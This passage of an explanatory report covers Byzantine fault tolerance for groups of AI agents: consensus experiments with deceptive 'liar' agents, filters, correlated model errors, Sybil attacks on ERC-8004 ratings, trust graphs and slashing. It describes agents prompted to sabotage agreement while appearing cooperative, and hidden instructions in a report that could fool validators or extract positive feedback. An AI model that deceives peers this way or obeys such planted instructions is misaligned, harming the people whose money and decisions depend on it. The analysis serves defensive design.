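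Their system stays safe however slow the network is, but it makes progress only if delays do not keep growing. They used it to run a shared file service that was 3% slower than a standard service on a single computer. Tolerating lying participants has therefore been practical for decades when the software follows fixed rules.

### Agreeing on a record and agreeing on a judgement

Castro and Liskov require every computer to start in the same state and to produce the same result from the same operation. A blockchain's fixed rules for transferring tokens meet this requirement.

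Honest agents can disagree on matters of judgement. Suppose a buyer puts $500 in escrow for a market report, and seven AI agents vote on whether the report meets the order. Two honest agents may read the same report and vote differently, and one agent may change its vote if run again. Lamport and colleagues wrote that majority voting relies on all working processors giving the same output for the same input, which language models do not reliably do.

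Agents can also agree on a bad decision. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They argued that traitors could swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice would count as bad. But an escrow vote can have a wrong answer even when honest voters are divided. If the report's figures are invented and only half of the honest agents notice, a single dishonest vote can release the money.

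Lamport and colleagues point out that when a sensor gives a meaningless reading, an agreement procedure can only make every processor use that same reading. Blockchains have the same problem with outside data, which they get from services called oracles. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it actually rained.

A network can separate agreeing on the votes from judging the report. Each agent sends its vote to the ledger as a signed transaction, and a smart contract counts the votes and releases the money if enough agents approve. The validators ensure that everyone sees the same votes and total, so the agents don't have to negotiate with each other. The agents can still misjudge whether the report deserves the money.

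### Language models trying to agree on a number

Several research groups have tested whether language models can reach agreement by talking. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a very easy joint decision. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one of these numbers. No agent gains more from one number than from another.

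In each round, every agent announces a number and a short justification to all the others, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

Even without liars, only 41.6% of the runs ended in valid agreement. The study used two open models from Alibaba. Qwen3-14B, the larger one, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Bigger groups did worse, with success falling from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen. Runs usually failed because they ran out of time. The paper reports 600 runs, but 25 runs for each combination of two models, three group sizes and two prompts would total only 300.

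When nobody lies, a few lines of ordinary code would reach agreement every time. Each agent could announce its starting number and then adopt the lowest number it has heard.

A warning about possible liars reduced agreement even when there were none. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and the warning doubled the time to agree. But the prompt without the warning told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust each other. The prompt with the warning also included a rule that all agents, including any liars, had to propose the same number to win. An agent that took this rule literally would keep waiting for a liar to agree. The 16-point difference therefore measures more than the effect of caution.

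Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The liars' prompt told them to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one liar made the success rate collapse. The liars mostly kept the group from finishing, and rarely got it to stop without a valid agreement.

Groups with up to three liars satisfy the 3f + 1 bound, because three liars require at least ten agents in total and these groups had eight honest agents plus the liars. A fixed algorithm could therefore have guaranteed that the honest agents ended up with the same number. The task was also easier than the classical problem, because the liars had to send the same message to everyone. If all agents see the same list of numbers, any fixed rule, such as taking the lowest, gives the honest agents the same answer regardless of how many others are lying. The number they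 agree on might still have come from a liar.

The voting rule helps explain the timeouts. With three liars among eleven agents, stopping takes eight votes. If the liars withhold theirs, the game continues until all eight honest agents vote to stop or time runs out.

A stalled decision is usually better than a wrong payment, but someone may profit from the delay. Suppose an escrow contract holds the payment for a report and refunds the buyer if the agents don't agree by a deadline. The buyer could then get the report for free with the help of just one agent that can delay agreement until the deadline passes.

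The study is limited because it tested only two small models from the same family, the liars used one strategy, and the instructions may have confused the honest agents. Frontier models would probably do better at choosing a number. Still, the experiment shows that having enough honest members does not guarantee agreement. Under the theorem, a suitable algorithm exists, but a language model told to "reach consensus" may not be following one.

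### Putting a fixed rule around the model

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether a classical algorithm could fix this. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model from Meta, played a similar number game with liars added. Partly hidden cooperation made the liars more dangerous, because some pushed for high numbers and others for low ones to split the group. As in the earlier study, the agents often failed to agree even when the 3f + 1 bound held.

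They then added a filter that runs before the model sees the other agents' numbers. If up to f agents may be lying, the software sorts the numbers and removes the f lowest and the f highest. Suppose seven agents are deciding how much to refund a buyer, and two of them may be lying. The proposals are $0, $20, $21, $22, $22, $23 and $500. The filter removes $0, $20, $23 and $500, and leaves $21, $22 and $22. Whatever the liars propose, every remaining number is between the lowest and highest honest proposals.

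With the filter, the agents agreed in nearly every run. In one set of ten-run comparisons, it raised the success rate from 10% to 100% with two liars, and from 30% to 100% with four. Four liars probably don't do less harm than two, so the exact percentages from so few runs don't mean much, but the filter improved the success rate at every setting. With six liars and no filter, every run failed, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

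In practice, nobody knows the exact number of liars, so Anand and Pappas also tested a filter that discarded the six highest and six lowest numbers when there were only four, two or no liars. The agents agreed in every run, compared with only 60% of runs without liars or a filter. The filter therefore seems to help partly by narrowing the range of numbers a weak model has to choose from.

The test favoured the filter because the liars pushed towards the extremes, which it removes, and didn't know it was there. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer liar could evade it by staying within the honest range. The filter also needs answers it can sort, such as prices or refunds, so it doesn't suit a yes-or-no vote on whether to release $500, which has no extremes to discard.

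### Scoring answers instead of negotiating

For answers in words, researchers have used scoring instead of sorting. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents give each answer five scores for qualities such as factual accuracy and logic. Software combines the evaluators' scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and selects the highest-scoring answer. One absurd score can shift an average a long way, but a geometric median resists a dishonest minority.

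This avoids a weakness of systems in which the group votes on one leader's proposal. A majority may accept the leader's mediocre answer even when another agent has a better one, and each dishonest leader wastes a round. But Jo and Park assume that most workers and most evaluators are honest, and that honest agents do not make unusually bad errors. If most evaluators overlook the same invented figure, the median will not reflect the error.

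*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each agent answers a question, scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and discards some of the answers that score lower than its own. It then uses the remaining answers to revise its own, and repeats the process. An earlier method relied on the confidence that each agent reported for itself, which a lying agent can set to 100%.

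The experiment used 100 mathematics problems and a group of four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one adversary. With the new method, the majority of honest agents got 78% to 79% of the problems right, depending on which agents could communicate with each other. With self-reported confidence, they got 38% to 49% right.

In another test, four honest agents used a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, to solve problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, alongside three adversaries. After six rounds, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of the problems with the new method and 10.0% with the older one. But the honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, so although the new method limited the damage from talking to adversaries, a vote without discussion would have done better.

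This experiment measured correct answers, so it doesn't show how often frontier models would reach agreement in the number game. It also included more faulty agents than the 3f + 1 bound allows, which is two in a group of seven. The method guarantees only that an answer that survives the filter scores at least as well as the worst answer from a reliable agent, and the agent doing the filtering assigns those scores. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could discard correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only one kind of adversary, which repeated a weaker model's answers with false confidence.

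Cost is another obstacle. Each agent calls its model once to answer the question and twice in each round. Seven agents running six rounds make 91 calls, which is hard to justify for a typical x402 payment of five cents.

### When honest agents are wrong together

The 3f + 1 bound limits the number of faults, whatever their cause. In a vote on a judgement, an honest agent that gets the answer wrong does as much damage as a liar, so Lee and colleagues count as Byzantine an agent that follows the protocol but gives wrong answers. An honest group can therefore exceed the bound if enough members make mistakes at the same time.

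Suppose seven AI validators vote on whether to release escrowed funds. They can tolerate two faults, and a decision needs five votes. Each validator is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, none is wrong in 47.8% of cases, exactly one in 37.2%, exactly two in 12.4%, and three or more in the remaining 2.6%.

Now suppose half of each validator's errors come from something that fools all seven, such as a well-forged invoice. All seven are then wrong together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time, so three or more are wrong in another 0.4% of all cases, for a total of 5.4%. If the validators made all their errors together, the total would be 10%.

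| Errors that all seven share | Three or more wrong | Five or more wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| Half | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The last column matters most to someone with money in escrow. With three or four wrong votes, neither side has the five votes it needs, so the decision stalls. With five or more, the group makes the wrong decision. Independent errors would cause a wrong decision in about one in 5,700 group votes, but if half of the errors are shared, the rate rises to one in 20. Shared errors therefore make failures more common and also replace stalled votes, which someone can still review, with unanimous mistakes.

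Adding validators helps only with independent errors. Thirteen validators can tolerate four faults, and if their errors are independent, more than four fail in only 0.6% of cases. If half of their errors are shared, the network exceeds its fault limit in at least 5% of cases, however many validators it adds.

Liars and honest mistakes count towards the same limit. If one of the seven validators always votes for the wrong answer, two honest mistakes are enough to exceed it. Even with independent errors, wrong votes exceed the limit in 11.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% without the liar.

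An attacker can cause shared errors deliberately. Corrupting three separately run validators normally requires bribing three operators or breaking into three computers. If all seven validators use the same language model, one report with a hidden instruction might deceive them all. On a network that takes deposits from validators who vote wrongly, many honest operators could lose money at once.

Castro and Liskov saw this problem in ordinary software. They assumed that computers fail independently, and wrote that for this to hold under attack, the computers would need different software versions, operating systems, passwords and administrators. They concluded that their method cannot hide a software error that occurs on every computer.

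Having separate teams write the same program is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review of Castro and Liskov's paper, notes that programmers tend to make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in a 1986 experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. The researchers ran each program on a million inputs, and every program failed on fewer than 1% of them. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent errors would produce, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

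### Does mixing models help?

Using models from different companies is like having separate teams write the same program. Two studies from 2025 suggest that this helps less than one might hope, especially with the best models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

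The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is different from the share of common errors in the table above. In a yes-or-no vote, two wrong agents always choose the same answer. The important figure for an escrow vote is therefore how often the models fail on the same case, which an owner would have to measure on the kind of work her agents judge.

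Shashwat Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap after allowing for their accuracy. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. This is a problem for a system like Jo and Park's, because evaluators may favour an answer that contains the kind of error they would make.

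Mixing models is still worthwhile if it removes some of the shared errors. In the example with seven validators, if half of the errors were shared instead of all of them, the rate of wrong decisions would fall from 10% to 5%. If only a tenth were shared, it would fall to about 1%. Even that rate is more than 50 times the rate for independent errors, so an owner who assumes independence would badly underestimate her risk.

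Using different models can also mean using less accurate ones. Suppose an owner replaces seven copies of a strong model with seven different, weaker models that each err independently 25% of the time. Wrong decisions fall from 10% to 1.3%. However, the vote now stalls in about 23% of cases, whereas identical copies that always err together never stall. The switch might be worthwhile for a $50,000 payment that a person can review after a stalled vote, but not for thousands of small purchases that nobody has time to check.

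Validators that run different models can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. If all seven use the seller's own summary of the market report, they may all accept the same false claim. Lamport and colleagues recommended that a missile defence system have several radars as well as several computers to process their signals. Similarly, in the escrow vote, some agents could check the report's figures against other sources while others check whether it covers what the buyer ordered.

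## Fake identities and how networks resist them

A Sybil attack can break the 3f + 1 bound. In a group of 100 honest agents, an attacker needs to add only 50 fake identities to break it. With 201, he can reach a two-thirds quorum without any honest votes. Fake identities can also be used to exploit free trials and per-borrower loan limits.

### Douceur's result

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, named the problem in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He asked how a computer that knows other parties only through their messages could tell whether two identities belong to different parties. A trusted authority could vouch for each identity. Without one, the computer has to test the identities itself or rely on what other members of the network say about them.

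A test for fake identities must set a task that one machine cannot do for many identities at once, such as solving a puzzle within a minute. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest member to solve, so an attacker with 1,000 times that member's computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in the same minute and pass as 1,000 members. Everyone must also take the test at the same time. If newcomers take it one by one, an attacker with a single ordinary machine can collect any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another.

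Recommendations don't solve the problem either. Suppose a group admits anyone whom three members recommend. An attacker who gets three fake identities in can use them to recommend any number of others.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated testing. An open network can still resist them by making identities expensive, or by giving members influence in proportion to something scarce, so that splitting into many identities gains nothing. It can also bring back a trusted authority in a limited role.

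### Why AI agents make the attack cheaper

A convincing fake identity needs a history, because an account without one is easy to ignore. Attackers used to need people to write varied reviews, answer messages and make purchases, which cost more than creating the accounts. An AI agent can do all of this for each identity. Suppose 1,000 agents each make one five-cent purchase a day for a month. They spend $1,500, but the money returns to the attacker if he also runs the services they buy from. On x402, the facilitators even pay the gas, so he pays little more than the cost of running the models.

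Large numbers of agents are also less suspicious than large numbers of human accounts. A company may have good reasons to run 500 purchasing agents from one office, all using the same software and behaving similarly. From outside, they can look just like an attacker's 500 fake customers.

An attacker can even buy an identity that already has good ratings. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the feedback stays with the identity. A customer may therefore see good ratings that a previous owner earned.

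### Charging in computing power

Proof of work makes participants use computing power to solve a puzzle. A computer can solve it only by trying huge numbers of guesses, but anyone can check the answer immediately. In Bitcoin, participants called miners race to solve such puzzles, and the winner of each race adds the next batch of transactions. A miner with 10% of the computing power wins about 10% of the races, whether she uses one name or a thousand. Because all miners compete continuously, the race also satisfies Douceur's condition that the tests happen simultaneously.

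To control the ledger, an attacker needs more computing power than all the honest miners together, and has to pay for the machines and electricity. The same expense keeps out ordinary participants, because miners use specialised hardware and someone with a laptop has practically no chance of adding a block before they do.

A network could instead require one puzzle for each new identity. If a puzzle costs one cent to solve, 10,000 identities cost $100. The puzzle has to cost more than an attacker can gain from one more identity, and honest newcomers have to pay that cost too. To protect a free trial worth $2, the puzzle would have to cost more than $2, which is over 40 times the price of a typical five-cent purchase.

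### Stake, and votes that money can buy

Proof of stake replaces computing power with money. Ethereum, which adopted it in 2022, requires each validator to stake at least 32 ether, or about $80,000 at the exchange rate Zhang and colleagues use. Votes count in proportion to stake, so the 3f + 1 bound applies to money instead of computers. Two conflicting records cannot both become final if dishonest validators have less than a third of the total stake.

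An attacker gains nothing by dividing his stake among many identities. He has to tie up a lot of money, though he may get it back unless the protocol takes it as a penalty. People who can't spare $80,000 can join a pool, but the pool's operator usually runs the validator and casts its votes.

Stake-weighted voting gives up equality between members. If 999 agents each stake $10 and one stakes $10,000, that one agent holds just over half of the total stake and can outvote all the others combined.

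A network can't fix this just by changing the formula. Suppose it gives each account votes equal to the square root of its stake, so that the $10,000 account gets 100 votes instead of 10,000. Its owner can split the money into 100 accounts of $100, each with ten votes, and get 1,000 votes in total. Any formula that gives small accounts more votes per dollar rewards splitting, and one that gives large accounts more favours the rich even further. Only strict proportionality makes the number of accounts irrelevant, so a network that wants poorer members to count for more has to find out who its members are.

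The usual argument for letting wealth decide is that large holders have the most to lose if the network fails. This is reasonable for a ledger, because their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting it. The argument is much weaker when agents vote on whether a $500 market report is good enough to pay for. A wrong decision would hardly affect the value of a million-dollar stake, and its owner may know nothing about the market. Someone can also acquire votes just to use them once, as the attacker who drained Bonk DAO's treasury did.

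### Tying an agent to a person

A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real person who has only one such credential from the issuer. *Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes a design in which a person can use the credential with different services under different pseudonyms, and neither the services nor the issuer can link those pseudonyms. An owner could use her credential to vouch for her agents, and a network could then give her one vote however many agents she runs.

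An attacker would have to find real people willing to lend their credentials. If they charged $20 each, 10,000 identities would cost $200,000. Stealing credentials would cost less, and a corrupt issuer could create them for invented people for free. The issuer is the kind of trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary.

Such a system can exclude people who lack accepted documents or refuse to hand over biometric data. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, issues credentials after scanning a person's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data-protection authority ordered it to temporarily stop collecting such data. Companies pose a different problem because a company running 500 agents is not a person and may have thousands of employees or none.

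Compulsory credentials would also remove one reason for giving agents cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues list the ability to open an account without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI.

In 2026, ERC-8004 let anyone register an agent without proving that a person was behind it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that a future version limit each party's influence, and suggests verified identity as one way to recognise which reviewers belong to the same party. But a credential would show only that a person had vouched for an agent, not that she understood what the agent was doing or could stop it.

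### ERC-8004's three registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard in August 2025 to let agents from different organisations find and assess each other. According to Singh (2026), people from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote it. The standard defines three registries, which are smart contracts that anyone can read. It does not transfer money or set spending limits, although people sometimes mistake it for a payment interface.

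The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token and the address of a registration file. The file is usually stored outside the blockchain and contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. Anyone can use the registry to check which file belongs to which agent, but not whether the agent works as described.

The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. Each record contains a number, optional tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to details such as proof of payment.

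The Validation Registry lets an agent ask a chosen validator to check a piece of work, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. The standard leaves others to decide how validators check the work and what they lose if they lie. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working version of the registry on the main networks it studied by mid-May 2026. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that the standard was live on 0G's blockchain, again with only the identity and reputation registries.

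The rules for feedback became looser over time. In a draft on Ethereum's standards site, a client needed a signed authorisation from the agent to leave feedback, and scores had to be between 0 and 100. The draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible, since a dishonest agent could authorise its own fake clients. An agent could also refuse to authorise a client who was likely to complain. The version that went live dropped both requirements, and now anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators.

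### The price of a good reputation

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May, along with the linked files, gas fees and related x402 payments. The data include 173,473 identities and 155,300 ratings.

Even the 3% to 15% of identities that had a valid file and a declared service may not all have been working agents. The paper's abstract describes the service addresses as live, but its classification only requires the file to declare a service address. On Ethereum, 53% of identities had no file address at all. On BNB Smart Chain, tens of thousands of identities shared one description of a trading agent.

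Bulk registration doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, as a company registering agents for its customers might do.

The ratings are less reliable than the registrations. The registry can return the average of an agent's ratings, but it accepts almost any number as a rating, positive or negative. One extreme value is therefore enough to move the average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings, the value an attacker needs is:

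(n + 1) × target − n × current average

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,045 would bring its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still submit several ratings of 100. The number he needs, rounded up, is:

n × (target − current average) ÷ (100 − target)

An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. In the study, the median agent needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer, depending on the blockchain. The median cost of one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

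Using the median rating instead of the average would not stop an attacker who can create a majority of the ratings. If an agent has ten honest ratings, eleven fake ones determine the median, and they would cost about three cents on Base.

The study compares the $0.0027 cost of a fake rating with the $0.70 that the median agent on Base had received through x402, among agents whose payments the researchers could trace. The second figure is about 259 times the first. But the $0.70 is past income, not the profit from a fake rating, and the study did not examine whether manipulated scores led anyone to buy.

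ERC-8004 requires buyers to tell the registry which reviewers to include, rather than average every rating, and expects specialised services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. The explorer run by Quicknode, a blockchain infrastructure company, counts only ratings between 0 and 100 that have recognised tags (Quicknode, 2026). Such a filter removes the −155,045 but keeps a hundred fake ratings of 100. Removing those requires knowing which reviewers are independent, which is the problem Douceur described.

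Requiring proof of payment would help only if someone checked the proof. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Even a verified payment can come from an operator paying himself, and the circular payments that Ling and colleagues found on Base show that this costs little.

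### Tracing reviewers to their first funder

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* looked for reviewers under common control by tracing where their first money came from. A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay for gas, and the ledger shows which address sent it. The researchers followed these first transfers back as far as they could. If A funded B and B funded C, B and C belong to the same group. They also joined groups on different blockchains when the same address had funded both.

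This method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. The BNB Smart Chain sample was small, with only about 45 of 76 reviewers flagged. Without the flagged ratings, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no ratings left.

A common source of funds does not prove common control, because two strangers may both have withdrawn their first ether from the same exchange. The researchers excluded smart contracts as first funders, but exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, which the rule still counts. Tracing the money back through several transfers makes false links more likely, because it can also connect people whose friends used the same exchange. A platform that gives new users a little money for gas would also falsely link them.

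The method can also miss real groups if an attacker funds each account through a separate withdrawal from a different exchange, or uses a smart contract. The researchers examined contract-funded accounts separately and found that one operator on Base had funded 80 reviewers through the same contract. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 reviewers never made another transaction.

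The largest groups behave in ways that coincidence is unlikely to explain. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they submitted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. The evidence is much weaker for smaller groups that share only a funder, so the percentages are best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt.

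For agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Some groups may have been attacking competitors, but a service that automatically rates thousands of agents could produce the same pattern without any intent to help or harm them.

### Trust in limited amounts

A trust graph records who trusts whom and how much. It can limit what a group of fake identities can do, even if none of them has been identified as fake. Earlier systems used such graphs to restrict unwanted messages, fake votes and fraud in online marketplaces. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents in AgentValve, a smart contract that allows a payment only if enough trust connects the buyer to the seller.

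Each link in the graph has a direction and a capacity in money. If A trusts B up to $10 and B trusts C up to $10, A can pay C up to $10 on the strength of B's trust. The money goes directly to C, but the contract reserves the same amount of capacity on both links so that no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- Positive feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth as much as the payment.
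- Neutral feedback, or silence until a deadline, only releases the capacity.
- Negative feedback permanently removes the reserved capacity.

In the paper's example, A and C are honest, while B is an attacker with four fake identities. Two links, each with a capacity of $10, lead from the honest agents to B's group. The identities in the group claim to trust each other up to $1,000, but any payment from an honest agent to the group has to use one of the two links. Once honest agents have $10 in unresolved payments on each link, the contract blocks further payments from them to the group. They can therefore have at most $20 at risk at one time. Adding 10,000 identities would not raise this limit, because payments to them would have to use the same two links.

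The same reasoning applies to a graph of any size. At any moment, the honest agents' exposure is at most the total capacity of the links from honest to dishonest agents. This bound holds for every possible division of the members into two groups, so the contract doesn't have to identify the dishonest agents.

The bound doesn't limit total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice that the work it received is worthless, the capacity becomes available again after the deadline. With a deadline of one week, the honest agents in the example could lose $20 a week, or $1,040 a year. This is a serious weakness when the buyers are language models, which may not recognise bad work. A seller could also hide an instruction in the work that tells the buyer to leave positive feedback, which would increase the seller's limit.

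A patient attacker can also earn a higher limit honestly. If he sells $500 worth of real data in small amounts and gets positive feedback, he gains up to $500 of capacity that he can later abuse. Copying data costs almost nothing, so he might even profit from these sales.

### Getting the first link

Someone new to AgentValve has no links and so can't trade. The system solves this with TrustRoots, starting members assumed to be honest. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee for a link from a TrustRoot, and a $50 fee buys $50 of capacity. An attacker who splits the $50 among 50 identities gets no more capacity in total. A new buyer can make its first payment to any seller that a TrustRoot's link covers.

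The design depends on choosing these members well. A corrupt TrustRoot could build large links to its accomplices, and newcomers could then pay those accomplices without any earlier reason to trust them. AgentValve therefore still needs a trusted authority, though its job is smaller than checking every identity.

Attackers can also pose as buyers and damage the trust between honest agents. If a malicious buyer pays through several honest agents and then leaves negative feedback, every link on the path loses capacity. But the attacker must first pay an honest seller to earn a link into the honest group, and AgentValve limits the length of each path. With a maximum of six links, an attacker can destroy at most $5 of capacity between honest agents for every dollar paid to them. The attacker may not really lose that dollar, since they may have received something useful for it or got a refund.

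### AgentValve in tests

Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph from payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum from late January to early August 2026. The graph had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, with a median link value of about $12. They treated every past payment as a sign of trust, which favors the system because some buyers may have been unhappy.

Adding up to 10,000 fake identities behind selected parts of the graph didn't change the exposure with AgentValve. With two simpler rules based on total feedback, the exposure rose to 10,000 times its level with one identity. The AgentValve result confirms that the software implements the bound. The attack followed a fixed script, so the test doesn't show how well real buyers would detect fraud or how attackers would adapt.

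The limits also blocked payments between honest agents. In the Ethereum graph, fewer than 2% of possible buyer–seller pairs had any path between them. Among 100 pairs that did, AgentValve could approve only half of the test payments when it allowed up to ten links per path and eight paths per payment. Most of the rest failed because the links lacked capacity. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, it approved every test payment at the same settings. The system may therefore work well in a mature market, but it would refuse many honest payments while the market is young.

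On Ethereum, the simplest AgentValve payment costs 4 to 21 cents in gas, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. Payments that use several links cost more, and adding feedback raises the cost of the simplest payment by roughly a third. The average x402 payment on Base is 5.5 cents, so these fees could easily exceed the price of the purchase. Ratings cost about a twentieth as much on Base as on Ethereum, and if the same were true of AgentValve, its simplest payment would cost between 0.2 and 1 cent there.

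## Deposits that are forfeited for misconduct

Ethereum confiscates ("slashes") deposits from validators that provably break its protocol, and several research groups have proposed doing the same to AI agents. This deters misconduct only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating and the loss affects whoever decides how the agent behaves. An Ethereum validator runs fixed software, so its operator decides whether it cheats. When a language model makes the decisions, the operator may lose the deposit over an action they didn't choose.

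### How Ethereum takes a deposit

*Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes slashing as three procedures: one produces evidence of a fault, one checks it, and one applies the penalty. In Ethereum, they are part of a longer sequence:

1. The operator locks up the minimum stake of about $80,000 in ether and receives the right to run a validator.
2. The validator votes on which transactions belong in the ledger and occasionally proposes a new batch of them, called a block. It signs every vote and every block.
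3. A validator must not sign two blocks for the same turn or cast two conflicting votes. Anyone who finds such a pair of signatures can submit it to the network as evidence.
4. The network dismisses the validator and immediately takes 1/4096 of its deposit, or about $20. A second penalty, about 18 days later, depends on how many other validators committed offences around the same time.
5. The rest of the deposit stays locked until about 36 days after the dismissal. Validators that leave voluntarily also have to wait, so they can't cheat and withdraw their money before anyone finds the evidence.

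The second penalty depends on the share of all stake that belongs to validators slashed within 18 days before or after the offence. Ethereum triples this share and takes that percentage of the deposit. If the slashed validators hold 1% of the stake, each loses 3% of its deposit. If they hold 10%, each loses 30%, or about $24,000, and if they hold a third, each loses its whole deposit.

The penalty grows with the share of stake involved because the danger to the ledger grows too. A single validator that signs twice can't do much harm, and often its operator has run the same key on two computers by accident. The penalty reaches 100% when a third of the stake is involved, which is enough for conflicting records to both become final.

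Ethereum doesn't slash validators for being offline, because going offline doesn't prove misconduct. Offline validators lose much smaller amounts, and these losses increase if so many are offline that the network can't finalise new blocks.

### When a ledger can punish its attackers

*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when a protocol can make attackers lose money without harming anyone else. An attack on Bitcoin might crash the currency's price, or lead the community to change the software so that existing mining machines become worthless. Either outcome would punish the attacker but also hurt honest holders or miners. Budish and colleagues call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if every attack that creates conflicting records costs the attacker money without harming honest participants.

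They proved three theorems about when this is possible:

| Honest participants | Messages | Attacker's share of resources | Can the protocol punish only the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes offline | Arrive within a known time | Half or more | No |
| Always online | May take arbitrarily long | A third or more | No |
| Always online | Arrive within a known time | Less than two-thirds | Yes, with stake and slashing |

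If a protocol has to keep working while some participants are offline, a group that hears nothing from the others must keep confirming payments. An attacker with half the resources can therefore keep a second ledger in secret and publish it later. Someone who joins afterwards can't tell which group was honest, so any rule that punishes the attacker could punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

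In the second case, messages between two honest groups are delayed, and the attacker helps each group confirm payments that conflict with the other's. By the time the groups compare records, he may have sold his stake.

Slashing is possible in the third case because honest validators can get proof of guilt before the attackers withdraw their deposits. The honest validators must then agree on a ledger that includes the penalties because, as *Too Late to Slash* points out, a validator may be slashed in one version of the ledger's history but not in another.

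The known time limit can be days or weeks, long enough for operators to contact each other outside the network. Budish and colleagues use this to justify Ethereum's long wait for withdrawals. Their result also supports Ethereum's penalties for offline validators, which encourage honest participants to stay online.

The positive theorem guarantees a penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that the penalty exceeds the attacker's profit. It also covers only conflicting records in the ledger, which leave signatures as evidence. An AI agent can sell a worthless market report without signing anything contradictory, so the theorem doesn't cover that kind of misconduct.

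### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose an agent's operator can gain G by cheating on a job. The network punishes cheating with probability p and mistakenly punishes honest work with probability q. A punished agent loses its whole stake, S.

Both kinds of agent collect the same fee, so it cancels out of the comparison. Apart from the fee, cheating brings in G − pS on average, while honest work brings in −qS. Honesty pays at least as well if:

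−qS ≥ G − pS, or S ≥ G ÷ (p − q)

If an agent can gain $10,000 by cheating on a job, and the network catches 20% of cheats but wrongly punishes 1% of honest work, the stake needed to deter cheating is at least $10,000 ÷ (0.20 − 0.01), or about $52,600. An honest agent then loses an average of $526 a job to mistaken penalties, which its fee has to cover. Locking up the stake for a week costs about another $50 if the money could otherwise earn 5% a year.

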